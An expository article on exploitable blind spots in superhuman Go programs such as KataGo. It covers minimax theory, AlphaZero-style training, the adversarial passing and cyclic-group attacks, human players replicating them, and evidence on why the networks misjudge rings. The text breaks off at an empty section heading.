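# Exploitable blind spots in superhuman game-playing AI and what they show about ideal-agent models

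## What is perfect play, and how do learned programs approximate it?

Programs that learn by playing against themselves have surpassed the best humans at chess, Go and several other games, but many still have blind spots. A blind spot is a class of positions that a player systematically misjudges, so an opponent can profit by steering towards them. The best-known case concerns KataGo, a free Go program far stronger than any professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent that beats KataGo in most games but loses to human amateurs.

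People often use an ideal-agent model to predict what a very capable system will do. The model assumes that the system chooses the best available action for its goal. Blind spots are evidence about how well that assumption holds, but judging this requires a definition of "best", and games have an exact one.

### Values, best responses and equilibria

In a two-player zero-sum game, such as chess, Go or two-player poker, whatever one player wins, the other loses. A strategy specifies, for every situation a player could meet, which action to take or the probability of taking each one. We write u(σ, τ) for the first player's average payoff when that player uses strategy σ and the second player uses τ. A best response to τ is a σ that maximizes u(σ, τ).

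A cautious first player looks for the strategy whose worst result is least bad, and can guarantee

max over σ of (min over τ of u(σ, τ)).

The second player can limit the first to the same expression with the max and min swapped. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two numbers are equal in every finite game of this kind. Their common value is the minimax value of the game. A pair of strategies that attains it is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player gains by changing strategy alone.

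In rock-paper-scissors, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss, the minimax value is 0, and the equilibrium strategy is to play each hand at random a third of the time. If an opponent plays rock half the time and the other two hands a quarter each, the best response is to always play paper, which wins half the rounds, loses a quarter and earns an average of 0.25 points per round. The equilibrium strategy averages 0 against this opponent and every other, while always playing paper loses every round to someone who always plays scissors. "Best" can therefore mean either the most profitable reply to one known opponent or the safest plan against all opponents, and "perfect play" refers to the safest plan.

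In chess and Go, both players see the whole board and there are no dice, so a perfect player doesn't need to randomise. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, set out the usual formalism, in which a game is a tree of histories. At each history one player picks a legal action, and each finished history gives each player a fixed payoff. One can then compute the value of every position to the first player, working backwards from the end. A finished game is worth the first player's payoff. A position is worth as much as its best successor if the first player is to move, and as much as its worst if the second player is. A perfect player always moves to a successor that keeps the current value, and so never turns a won position into a lost one.

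An ideal-agent model of a Go program assumes that the program plays perfectly, or close to it. The model is appealing because an observer who cannot guess any of a perfect player's moves can still predict that it will win from any winning position, against any opponent. This is a strong claim because it covers opponents the player has never met and positions that no sensible opponent would create.

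### Why nobody computes perfect play for chess or Go

The backward calculation solves noughts and crosses instantly. Chess has about 10^47 positions and shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, about 10^71, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026). Wang and colleagues cite roughly 10^172 for Go. A conventional chess program of 2017 examined some 70 million positions per second. At that speed, a single pass through the positions of chess would take more than 10^31 years, and Go would take about 10^125 times as long. Chess experts believe from experience, not enumeration, that perfect play leads to a draw.

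Strong programs therefore estimate the values they cannot compute. The blind spots discussed below are parts of the game tree where these estimates are far from the true values.

### How AlphaZero-style training works

Most strong Go programs and several chess programs use a method from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the procedure. KataGo follows it with changes that its creator explains in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019).

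A program such as AlphaZero or KataGo starts with a neural network that takes a position, proposes moves by giving each legal move a probability, and estimates who is likely to win. The parts that produce these two outputs are called the policy network and the value network, although in AlphaZero and KataGo they are two "heads" on one shared body. Both outputs are initial estimates, made without looking ahead.

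Monte Carlo tree search improves on them. From the current position the program grows a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. Each step of this growth is a playout; players of computer Go also speak of visits, and measure search effort in visits per move. A playout starts at the current position and walks down the tree. At every branch it takes the move c with the highest score, which in Wu's version of KataGo is

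V(c) + 1.1 × P(c) × √N / (1 + N(c)).

Here V(c) is the average value of the positions the search has examined beyond c, P(c) is the probability the policy gives c, N(c) is the number of playouts that have gone through c, and N is the total for all moves at that branch. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far, and the second favours moves with a high policy probability and few playouts. When the walk reaches a position outside the tree, the program adds that position, obtains the network's value for it and updates the averages along the path. After the last playout, the program normally plays the move with the most visits.

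The policy therefore guides the search, which can take a long time to try a move with a low policy probability. KataGo initially values an untried move at up to 0.2 below the position it is played from. With Wu's constants, a move with a policy probability of one in a thousand gets its first playout only after more than 30,000 others, provided that the estimated value of the policy's top move doesn't fall.

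Training turns the search into a teacher. The program plays a whole game against itself, with search choosing the moves for both sides. For each position it stores the visit counts, rescaled into a probability distribution π over moves, and at the end it records the result z, which is +1, 0 or −1. Gradient descent then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²,

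where v is the network's value estimate, p(a) is its probability for move a, and c in this formula is a small constant. The first term pulls the value estimate towards what actually happened. The second pulls the policy towards the move that the search preferred, and the third keeps the parameters small. The next round of games starts from a network whose first impressions already contain some of the last round's look-ahead, and the search adds more on top.

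Learned approximation works very well in chess. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the strongest chess program of the previous year, after four hours of training, and Silver and colleagues report that the fully trained version lost none of 100 games against it. In that match, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second, while Stockfish examined nearly a thousand times as many.

KataGo used much less computation for the same process. Wu trained the network to predict the final score and the final owner of each point as well as the winner, so a lost game gives some hint of where the play went wrong. Most moves in training also used a short search, which yields more games for the same computing time. The main run took 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors and produced 4.2 million games. The resulting program won 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero,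 after training with about a fiftieth of ELF OpenGo's computation. Training has continued in public since then on volunteers' computers, and in May 2024 the project added the first network of a larger type that it expected to be its strongest yet.

### Does self-play lead to perfect play?

In theory, self-play can reach a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. George Brown proposed one idealised form, fictitious play, in 1951. In every round, each player computes an exact best response to the average of everything the opponent has done so far, and the players' average strategies converge to an equilibrium. The averaging matters because a player who answers only the opponent's latest strategy in rock-paper-scissors will cycle endlessly from rock to paper to scissors.

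The convergence proof does not apply to actual training, which departs from the ideal in several ways. A search of a few hundred playouts improves on the policy but is far from an exact best response. AlphaZero generates its games with only the newest network and does not average over past strategies. KataGo's main run did test each new network, requiring it to win at least 100 of 200 games against the current one. That test measures progress against a similar network, not exploitability, which is how much the program would lose to a best response.

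Coverage is plausibly the most serious of these gaps. A few million games reach only a tiny fraction of Go's positions, and the network has to generalise to the rest. If it misjudges a kind of position that neither copy of itself steers towards, self-play doesn't expose the error and training doesn't correct it. Programmers add random noise to the policy during training so that the search tries unexpected moves, but the games still mostly reach positions that follow from moves the program already rates as reasonable.

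None of this shows how bad the remaining errors are. Wang and colleagues were certain in advance that KataGo had weak spots, since perfect play in Go is out of reach, but they expected self-play to have removed the easy ones. Before anyone tried to exploit them, it was reasonable to guess that the rest would be too subtle for a weak player to use.

Games with hidden information need different methods. A good poker strategy has to mix bluffs and honest bets in the right proportions, and Li and colleagues point out that AlphaZero-style search cannot minimise exploitability there.

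### The rules of Go that matter here

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move. In *The game of Go*, Tromp and Taylor reduce the rules to ten short statements, and KataGo's self-play used a slightly modified version of them.

Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a connected group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group and takes it off the board. A single stone in the open has four liberties, and a long group may have dozens.

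A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, or eyes, survives for good, and Go players call it alive. To capture it, the opponent would have to fill both eyes, but a stone played in either one would have no liberties while the other stayed open. A group with fewer than two eyes can die once the opponent surrounds it, unless it first makes two eyes, connects to a living neighbour or captures some of the surrounding stones. KataGo's rules also define a stricter category, pass-alive, for groups that the opponent could not capture even with unlimited consecutive moves.

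A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under area scoring, each player then gets one point for every stone they have on the board and one for every empty point surrounded only by their stones. White usually receives a few extra points, called komi, to compensate for moving second. Before counting, human players agree which stones are dead (unable to avoid capture) and remove them. The strict form of the Tromp-Taylor rules scores the board as it stands, so an uncaptured dead stone still counts and can prevent the opponent from scoring the empty points around it.

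The superko rule forbids any move that would recreate an earlier whole-board position. Without it, two players could capture and recapture the same single stone forever. A player who wants to retake such a stone must first play elsewhere, preferably with a threat that the opponent has to answer.

In a handicap game, the weaker player takes Black and places several stones before White's first move. Wang and colleagues judge that a human professional given nine stones would win practically every game against any opponent, human or machine.

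### What "superhuman" means for KataGo

KataGo's strength depends on how long it searches. Wang and colleagues estimated the Elo rating of its strongest network of 2022. On the Elo scale, a 400-point lead means about ten wins for every loss. The top human was rated 3,845 at the time.

| Visits per move | Estimated rating | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| No search | about 2,740 | weak professional |
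| 8 | about 3,060 | among the top 500 in the world |
| 512 | about 4,500 | over 600 points above the top player |

They estimated that superhuman play starts at around 128 visits, and found that each doubling of visits adds a roughly constant number of rating points. These ratings come from a chain of comparisons between programs, linked to human play by ELF OpenGo's 20 straight wins over four leading professionals. Chaining comparisons this way means assuming that if A is stronger than B and B stronger than C, then A will beat C by a predictable margin.

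A match in July 2026 gives a more direct comparison. Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, received a two-stone handicap against KataGo in every game. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) puts the handicap's value at about 17 points. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during Shin's turns, while Shin had five hours. Shin lost the first game badly and won the other two, by 4.5 and 11.5 points. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that few in the Go world had expected this, since KataGo had crushed other professionals at the same handicap. In the deciding game, Shin planned to avoid fights and protect his lead, a sound, conventional strategy that involved no trick against the program.

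## How can a weak program beat a superhuman Go program?

A program that plays Go badly can beat KataGo if it is trained only to do that. Wang and colleagues froze a KataGo network (the victim) and trained a much smaller network (the adversary) on games against it. The adversary found two ways to make KataGo lose games it was winning, neither of which would fool an ordinary club player.

### The method began with simulated robots

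In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues first used this kind of attack on programs that other researchers had trained by self-play to control simulated humanoid robots. In one contest, a blocker tries to stop a runner from reaching a finish line. A normal blocker won 47% of the time. An adversarial blocker won 86% of the time, after less than 3% as much training as the runner. It never stood up. It lay on the floor in contorted positions, and the sight of it made the runner move badly.

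To check this explanation, the researchers blinded the runner by making its input always show an opponent in a typical starting position. The blinded runner beat the adversary 99% of the time. Against a normal blocker, as expected, blinding the runner raised its losses from 47% to 78%. The adversary had therefore been winning almost entirely by affecting what the runner saw, rather than by getting in its way. Odd behaviour alone was not enough, since a blocker that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the time.

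Freezing the victim turns the attack into an ordinary learning problem. In any situation s, the victim's action b comes from a fixed probability distribution π(b | s), so the adversary can treat the victim as part of its environment. Standard reinforcement learning then trains the adversary to maximise its reward, which approximates what game theory calls a best response to the victim. This training doesn't reward the adversary for playing well against any other opponent.

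The robots fell far short of human standards, so these results left open whether a superhuman player would have similar weaknesses. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. They also limited the attacker to placing stones or passing, like any player. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position and see its move probabilities and value estimate, but could not look at the weights, and KataGo did not learn during the attack. Anyone who can run a copy of a Go program has this much access, and a real attacker could do more because KataGo's weights are public.

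An adversary could beat KataGo simply by being a better Go player. To rule that out, the researchers tracked how much computation the adversary used and looked for a third player that loses to KataGo but beats the adversary. If the adversary were just stronger than KataGo, it would not lose to that third player.

### Training against a frozen KataGo

Wang and colleagues call their training method victim-play. It works like AlphaZero-style self-play, except that the opponent is always the victim, a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learns only from positions where it is its turn to move, because the aim is to exploit KataGo, not imitate it.

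The tree search needs a matching change. KataGo's search uses its own network for both players and looks for the opponent's strongest reply, so a trap that a good reply would refute scores badly. The adversary's search uses the usual formula for the adversary's moves but samples the victim's moves from the probabilities given by the victim's own network. Suppose that only one move escapes a trap and KataGo's network gives that move a probability of 1%. In about 99% of the playouts that reach the trap, KataGo misses that move, so the adversary's search rates the trap highly.

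This version of the search models a KataGo that picks moves from its neural network alone, without looking ahead. A more exact version runs a full KataGo search at every victim turn in the adversary's tree, which multiplies the computation by the number of visits the victim uses. Against a victim with 4,096 visits, an adversary with 600 visits could need more than two million network evaluations for a single move. The main experiments used the simpler version.

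The adversary's network has 6 blocks of layers, compared with 40 in the victim's, and each evaluation takes about a fiftieth of the computation. Its training started from random weights because copying KataGo's would have broken the rules of the attack, and because the researchers wanted it to find weaknesses instead of becoming a stronger conventional player. A random network loses almost every game against a strong one, but the adversary could still learn from those losses because, like KataGo, it was also trained to predict the final score and the owner of each point.

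The researchers also trained the adversary on a curriculum of increasingly strong victims. The KataGo project publishes networks from its whole training history, so the adversary could begin against an early, weak one and move to a later one once it won more than half its games. For the second of the two attacks, the curriculum continued after the adversary had reached the strongest network. The victim then began to search, and its search budget grew in steps from 2 visits per move to 131,072. The adversary had to win 75% of its games before each of these steps.

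### The passing attack

The first adversary claims one corner of the board and scatters stones through the rest. KataGo surrounds these stray stones, judges the area to be its own, and passes. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game. The rules used in these games remove a stray stone only if it lies inside a pass-alive group, and KataGo's groups are not yet pass-alive. KataGo therefore scores almost nothing for its large area, and the adversary wins with its corner.

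This adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the strongest KataGo network of the time, which played without search. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computation used to train that network. In 250 games examined more closely, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After its last move, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5% and predicted a winning margin of 135 points on average. The adversary's next move ended the game, and KataGo lost by an average of 86 points.

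Human players would call the stray stones dead and award KataGo the game, so some critics suspected that KataGo passed because it was following human custom. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off every option for human-style play. KataGo's network receives the scoring rules as input, and it had trained on the rules used in these games at least as often as on any others. Passing was therefore a mistake under the rules KataGo was given.

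The passing attack worked only when KataGo did little search. At 8 visits per move, the standard adversary's win rate fell to 15%. A more exact version, which simulates KataGo's search, still won 88% of games at 8 visits but only 8% at 16, and by 32 visits the attack had stopped working. KataGo needs more search than that to be superhuman, so the passing attack never beat a superhuman player.

The researchers then patched KataGo so that it could pass only when every legal move lay inside its own uncapturable territory. The first adversary lost all of its 1,000 games against the patched program. The patch weakened KataGo only slightly, since the patched version won 461 of 1,000 games against the original when both used 2,048 visits. But it created a new weakness in seki, a standoff in which whoever moves first loses stones and the right choice is often to pass. One experimental adversary learned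 to set up such standoffs and beat the patched program, though it lost to the original.

### The cyclic attack

Next, the researchers trained a new adversary from scratch against the patched KataGo. It used several strategies over hundreds of millions of training steps. At around 220 million steps, it was winning by leaving KataGo with a huge group short of liberties. This worked when KataGo played without search but almost never when it used 4,096 visits. By 270 million steps, the adversary had mostly switched to attacking cyclic groups, in which KataGo's stones form a closed ring around some of the adversary's.

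In one typical game, KataGo plays Black with 1,600 visits per move, and the adversary plays White. White's first moves are poor, and before move 10 KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 90%. A strong human would also be happy with Black's position.

At move 20, White starts building a small square group in one quarter of the board. The group is dead by normal standards. Elsewhere, White plays mostly on the second and third lines from the edge, which leaves the centre to KataGo, playing Black. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo's strength in the centre makes it more likely to ignore later white moves there.

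Black's stones have to go around the "dead" white stones, and from move 74 White uses this to steer Black into forming a complete ring. Over more than a hundred moves, White also surrounds the ring from outside. Unless Black reacts, White can then fill the ring's liberties one by one.

KataGo, playing Black, has simple ways to save the ring until White plays move 189. According to the Go expert on the research team, a person who had played for only a few months might find one, but KataGo plays elsewhere. After move 189 the ring cannot escape. The game continues for another 109 moves, but KataGo cannot recover.

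In games like this one, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. The network seems to count a ring's liberties more than once and so greatly overestimate its safety.

The adversary gives up most of the board to prepare this single capture, so it wins or loses by a wide margin. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's page of game records, lists ten games against the patched program at 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight by 47.5 to 133.5 points and lost two by 155.5 and 231.5 points.

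### How much does more search help KataGo?

Wang and colleagues also tested the finished adversary against KataGo without the patch. The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last three rows are far above the level where superhuman play begins, so no human could beat the program in those rows by conventional play. The patch made little difference, and at 4,096 visits the adversary won 95.7% of 1,052 games against the patched program.

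More search clearly helps KataGo, but how much it helps at the highest visit counts is uncertain. With 50 games per row, the 95% interval for the attacker's win rate runs from about 69% to 90% at one million visits and from 58% to 83% at ten million. Chance could explain the drop between those two rows, but not the drop from 97.3%. To finish the games in reasonable time, the researchers ran the ten-million-visit search on 1,024 parallel threads, and more threads tend to weaken KataGo's play at a given number of visits.

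More search is not a practical defense. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The team also picked five positions from games KataGo had lost at a million visits, each the last point at which it could still have won. Even with a billion visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all five.

The adversary's timing helps explain this. In 25 of its wins against the ten-million-visit victim, KataGo's last chance to save the game came an average of 8.4 moves before the fastest possible capture. In a sample of an earlier adversary's wins against victims that searched less, the average was 6.4 moves. To notice the longer traps, a search has to look further ahead, through positions that the network keeps judging safe.

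The adversary does not out-calculate KataGo, and searching beyond 600 visits does not help it. In all ten of its losses that the team's expert examined, it had set up a ring or a shape one stone short of a ring. In four of them it could have captured the ring but delayed, in some cases because its search modeled KataGo as a program that doesn't look ahead and so would not save the ring.

The attack took a lot of computation, though less than building KataGo. Training the cyclic adversary took the equivalent of about 2,200 days on one V100, a graphics processor used in data centres, or 14% of a low estimate of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary played only about a million games, fewer than 2% as many as KataGo had, but games against a deeply searching victim are computationally demanding. A version trained with roughly half of the adversary's total training computation already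 won 94% of its games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits.

All these figures apply to one network. A member of the Online Go Server forum points out in *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo* that the KataGo project released this network in June 2022, before starting to train on cyclic positions. Later networks resist this adversary much better, but new attacks have beaten them too.

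### The adversary loses to beginners

Tony Wang, the study's first author and a novice at Go, played both adversaries and won every game. He beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points and the passing adversary by 253.5 and 314.5, according to *Human games*, another page of the project's website.

The researchers also put the cyclic adversary on KGS, an online Go server, for a month. It played more than 2,300 games against the public and settled at a rank of about 17 kyu, which is novice level. This is better evidence of its weakness than a few games against one of the people who built it.

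These tests may understate the adversary's strength against humans, because its search still modeled its opponent as KataGo and so predicted human replies badly. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of humans would have changed much, since their adversaries often do poorly even against other versions of KataGo, but they did not test this directly. Whatever its exact rank, the adversary is far weaker than KataGo against people, so the adversary, KataGo and humans are hard to rank in a single order of strength.

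### Other programs make the same mistake

Next the team tested the cyclic adversary, without training it further, against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero, a volunteer-built program in the style of AlphaZero, and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. Leela Zero had up to 40,000 visits per move and ELF OpenGo had 80,000.

These rates are low, but the adversary's search was still predicting KataGo's moves, so it often mispredicted the real opponent's. A player of about 17 kyu should essentially never beat either program, and even the best professionals almost never do.

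The other programs can misjudge rings too, despite the small win rates against them. In a forum thread called *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, KataGo's creator, David Wu, reports testing Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and probably a third program, MiniGo, on cyclic positions, which they all misjudged as KataGo did. Wu adds that the moves needed to create such a position could differ between programs, because each tends to play differently. An adversary that has learned to steer KataGo into a ring may therefore fail to do the same to Leela Zero, even though Leela Zero would misjudge the ring if one formed.

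### Humans can copy the attack

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the study's authors, tested the adversary's method by studying its games and then playing without a computer's help. Like the adversary, Pelrine set up an inner group, let the program surround it, then surrounded the program's ring and made the capture certain before the program reacted. A human player also has to hold enough of the rest of the board throughout the game for the capture to decide it.

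Pelrine beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. *Human games* also reports that Pelrine won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. On KGS, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo-based bot that was unconnected to the researchers and was then the strongest on the server. Pelrine captured the ring in the remaining game too, but the bot was far enough ahead to win anyway.

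Pelrine then gave the same bot a head start of three, five and nine stones, and won each time. In the nine-stone game, the bot's stones surrounded the inner group from the start. Pelrine had closed the outer ring by move 141, but it had so many gaps that the bot could easily have lived or captured key stones. The bot did neither, and resigned after move 227.

Nine stones is a huge handicap to give the program. Shin Jin-seo needed to receive two stones to win the 2026 match. He faced a much later version of the program, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but ordinary Go strength still cannot explain Pelrine's handicap game.

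These human wins show that a person can learn the attack as a plan and use it in new positions, against programs whose networks that person has never examined. The adversary's record alone could not show this, because an attack found by a neural network might have consisted of exact sequences of moves or of patterns too subtle for a person to see.

Other players soon learned the trick too. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo*, forum members work it out from the published games. One got a KataGo bot to let a large group die but still lost, because the capture wasn't worth enough. Another beat a bot using 50 playouts per move, which is strong but not superhuman. The team's summary, *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), reports that the Chinese program FineArt also has a similar weakness.

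Ke Jie, an eight-time world champion who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, described how to beat Go programs in a livestream that 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reported in August. He said a player can win by playing dumb and making messy moves, because the program follows along and its position slowly dies. He added that researchers had first beaten a strong AI with a very weak one, and that humans had then beaten strong programs too, even when giving them a nine-stone handicap.

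Ke also claimed that knowing about this bug in 2017 would have been enough to beat AlphaGo. This is plausible because programs with a similar design make the same mistake, but nobody has tried the attack on that version of AlphaGo. The report also doesn't name the current programs Ke had in mind, so the remarks are weak evidence of how well the trick works on the newest networks.

### Had anyone noticed the weakness before?

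KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and amateurs used it to practise and to analyse their games. Even so, Wang and colleagues write that, as far as they know, nobody had exploited either weakness before. They had not heard of the problem with rings until their adversary found it.

In another forum thread, *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu explains that some people already knew Go programs misjudged two-headed dragons, rare ring-shaped groups that can live with eyes that would normally be false. Wu dates the discovery, and the tests on other programs, to about 2020 or 2021. Wu says the new development was that someone had built a program that deliberately plays for such positions.

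The two accounts are compatible. Wu knew that KataGo misjudged a kind of position that hardly ever comes up, so the flaw seemed unimportant. Wang and colleagues showed that an opponent can bring that position about in nearly every game and that KataGo does not avoid it. The programs' other known weaknesses had not led to a comparable attack. For example, KataGo used to misread ladders, long chases across the board that beginners learn early, until Wu added hand-written code to fix this. According to Wang and colleagues, the cyclic attack stood out because it wins consistently, works against top programs even when they search deeply, and doesn't depend on an exact sequence of moves.

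Once the attack was public, Wu urged players in *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo* to think of the flaw as a "consistent misevaluation" rather than a weakness. A player who knows that KataGo overrates the safety of rings can predict its behaviour even in positions new to both of them. KataGo will leave its own endangered ring undefended, and it may also fail to attack an opponent's ring that it could capture. An observer who assumed that KataGo always finds the best move would get both predictions wrong.

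## Why do Go programs misjudge the positions that beat them?

KataGo loses to the cyclic attack because its neural network rates a doomed ring of stones as safe and its search relies on that rating. Researchers have measured this error closely and know roughly where in the network it appears, but they know less about why training produced it. The leading explanation, from KataGo's creator David Wu, is still partly conjecture.

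### KataGo's confidence in a lost game

In the games it loses to the cyclic adversary, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before the capture. Wang and colleagues measured the error at each stage by binary cross-entropy, a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability that KataGo gave to the actual result. A 99% estimate of winning gets a penalty of 0.01 after a win and 4.6 after a loss, while a 50% estimate gets 0.69 either way. In the games KataGo lost, its average penalty was well above the level of ordinary self-play for most of the game, and came close to that level only in the last 40 to 50 moves. KataGo was using 4,096 visits per move, so a superhuman amount of search had not corrected the network's estimates.

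In some games the losing program's estimate swung wildly before it settled on a loss. The adversary's estimates changed slowly and were less confident, although its network is much smaller.

When a program already rates a win as almost certain, a defensive move can barely improve its estimate. Early in its training, the adversary won by capturing large groups that were short of liberties. As it got better at beating KataGo's later networks this way, it started to lose more often to an old, weaker one. The team's Go expert suspects that the old network missed the trap too. When far ahead, it played many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group.

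### What changes inside the network when a ring closes?

Wang and colleagues tested what the network reacts to by comparing its evaluations of pairs of almost identical positions, without any search. In one pair, taken from a game between a human and KataGo, changing the colour of a single stone opened the ring without changing any group's liberties or prospects, or the best next moves. The score changed by at most a point. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two boards very differently, which is strong evidence that the closed ring itself causes the error.

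The researchers then looked at the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes before producing an answer. KataGo's 2022 network had about 40 main layers, each with 256 channels. Each channel held one number for every point on the board.

The two boards produced similar activations at layer 25, but at layer 26 two or three channels differed across the whole board. The same channels stood out in a pair of positions the researchers built by hand. They differed less when the ring was safe anyway, and showed nothing unusual when the ring was already broken and the researchers changed an irrelevant stone. The channels therefore seem to respond to rings rather than to any small change.

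Wang and colleagues also compared the 2022 network with a later one that had trained on some ring positions. When both evaluated the same ring, they differed most in those channels. Other networks from the same period, which had only ordinary training, were much closer to the 2022 network.

The error may begin before layer 26. The two networks start to differ after about layer 11 and differ clearly by layers 21 and 22, as measured by the largest difference in activation at each layer. The team only observed the channels and did not alter them to test whether KataGo's judgement would change, so the study shows where the error is most visible but not what causes it. These details also describe an older design, since the KataGo project began switching its self-play to transformers, a different type of network, in August 2026.

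### Wu's explanation: a local way of counting

The KataGo networks in these experiments were convolutional, with each layer computing its values for a point from the three-by-three square centered on that point. Apart from some whole-board summaries, information therefore moves only one point per layer. To judge a group that stretches across half the board, the network has to pass information along the stones step by step.

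Wu thinks that the network learned to pass running totals. If a count of three liberties reaches a stone from the east, and the stone has one liberty of its own, a count of four continues to the west. We can write this as a formula. Let ℓ(s) be the number of liberties next to stone s. After k steps, the count that stone s passes to its neighbour t is

m_k(s→t) = ℓ(s) + Σ m_{k−1}(r→s),

where the sum runs over the neighbours r of s that belong to the same group, except t, and all counts start at zero.

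This works on a line of stones. The counts at each stone stop growing once those from the far ends have arrived, and adding the counts from both sides gives the group's total. (A liberty that touches two stones needs a small correction.) A ring has no ends, so the counts keep going round and add the same liberties again on every lap. In a ring of 20 stones with 8 liberties, the counts have gone round twice in each direction after 40 steps, and each stone receives a total of about 32. A group with 32 liberties would be in no danger, so a player who believed that number would sensibly play elsewhere.

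In *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu calls this kind of account an oversimplification and adds that the network may count eyes in the same way. A correct method would have to track which stones it had already counted, which is harder to learn and uses more of the network. Small rings cause no trouble because a few layers can cover the stones around a single eye, and such shapes are very common.

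A member of the forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS* suggested instead that KataGo treats the stones inside the ring as dead and overlooks that they still occupy some of the ring's liberties. Wu's tests count against this. When Wu edited many misjudged positions so that the ring was open but the inner stones were still surrounded, the error went away. The error also didn't depend on whether most of the ring's liberties were outside it or shared with the inner group. KataGo handles ordinary problems with inner liberties well enough when there is no large ring.

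The tests support the claim that KataGo fails on large rings in particular. They don't show that the network adds up liberties repeatedly around the ring, because nobody has identified that calculation in its layers. Wu was a little over 70% confident that the explanation is broadly right. Tseng, McLean and colleagues found the same weakness in a Go program built on a transformer (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024), so convolution cannot be the whole cause.

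### Rings are rare, and no two are alike

A wrong method can survive training if it almost never makes the program lose a game. Wu estimates that the local method gives the right answer in more than 99.9% of natural games. Even when the count is wrong, eyes that would normally be false often keep the ring alive. A notable case comes up in professional Go only every few years.

These are an expert's estimates, not counts from KataGo's training games, but some indirect evidence supports them. After the attack became public, Wu started a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's self-play games from positions that contained rings. Within two months, the network's evaluations of many such positions had changed dramatically. If rings had been that common before, the network would probably have already learned to judge them.

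Rings also differ in ways that change the right move. A ring may be solid or loosely connected, and it may have a large eye, a small one or none. The stones inside may be dead, alive or unsettled. The ring may be racing an outside group to see which runs out of liberties first, and it may contain another ring. These features combine into a huge number of cases. Ordinary capturing races are just as varied, and some are too hard even for professionals who have studied them all their lives, but self-play produces enough of them for a network to learn from. Wu thinks that what KataGo learns from ordinary races carries over poorly to races that involve rings.

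Tseng and colleagues also found that defenses transferred poorly from one ring to another. They trained a series of adversaries against successively repaired versions of KataGo, and every adversary attacked a ring. The rings differed in size, location and especially the shape of the stones inside. Humans find these differences slight and can defend against each kind of ring about equally well. KataGo's networks learned to beat the kinds they had encountered, but what they learned did not transfer smoothly to new ones.

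### Why doesn't the search see the capture coming?

KataGo evaluates the position correctly once the ring has been captured, so a search that followed the right moves far enough would show that it is losing. But the search spends its playouts on moves that the network recommends or that have scored well so far, and in these positions neither criterion favors moves that defend or attack the ring. Defending the ring appears to gain nothing because KataGo's estimated chance of winning is high after almost any move. The attacker's moves that fill the ring's liberties appear to be wasted, so the search seldom tries them.

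While all moves seem equally good, the search formula divides playouts roughly in proportion to the policy's probabilities. If the attacker needs four quiet moves to complete the capture and the policy gives each of them 5%, only about one playout in 160,000 will follow the whole sequence, even if KataGo ignores every one of those moves. A real search does better because the network's estimate usually drops before the end, but each extra move makes the trap much harder to find.

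Wang and colleagues tested how much search KataGo needs to detect the danger. Their expert took ten games that KataGo had lost to an earlier version of the adversary and picked the last position in each from which KataGo could still have won. KataGo had chosen a losing move in all ten positions when it played the games with 1,600 visits. It chose a winning move in two of the positions with 5,000 visits, in five with 50,000 and in eight with 500,000. The positions were fixed, so the improvement can't come from deeper search forming fewer rings.

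In six other positions, the ring could be captured just three moves after KataGo's decisive mistake. KataGo solved five of them with 500,000 visits. In the sixth, it still chose the wrong move with a million visits but found the right one with 2.5 million. It failed because its search was examining other moves, not because it had to look too far ahead, since even a beginner could read three moves ahead.

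In one position from the games, KataGo spread its search so thinly that every legal move received at least 50 of 10,000 visits, according to a post in *Potential rank inflation on OGS*. The player who posted this had turned off an analysis setting that deliberately widens the search. This is only one position, but it fits the idea that KataGo's evaluations did not favor one move over another.

### The gift attack

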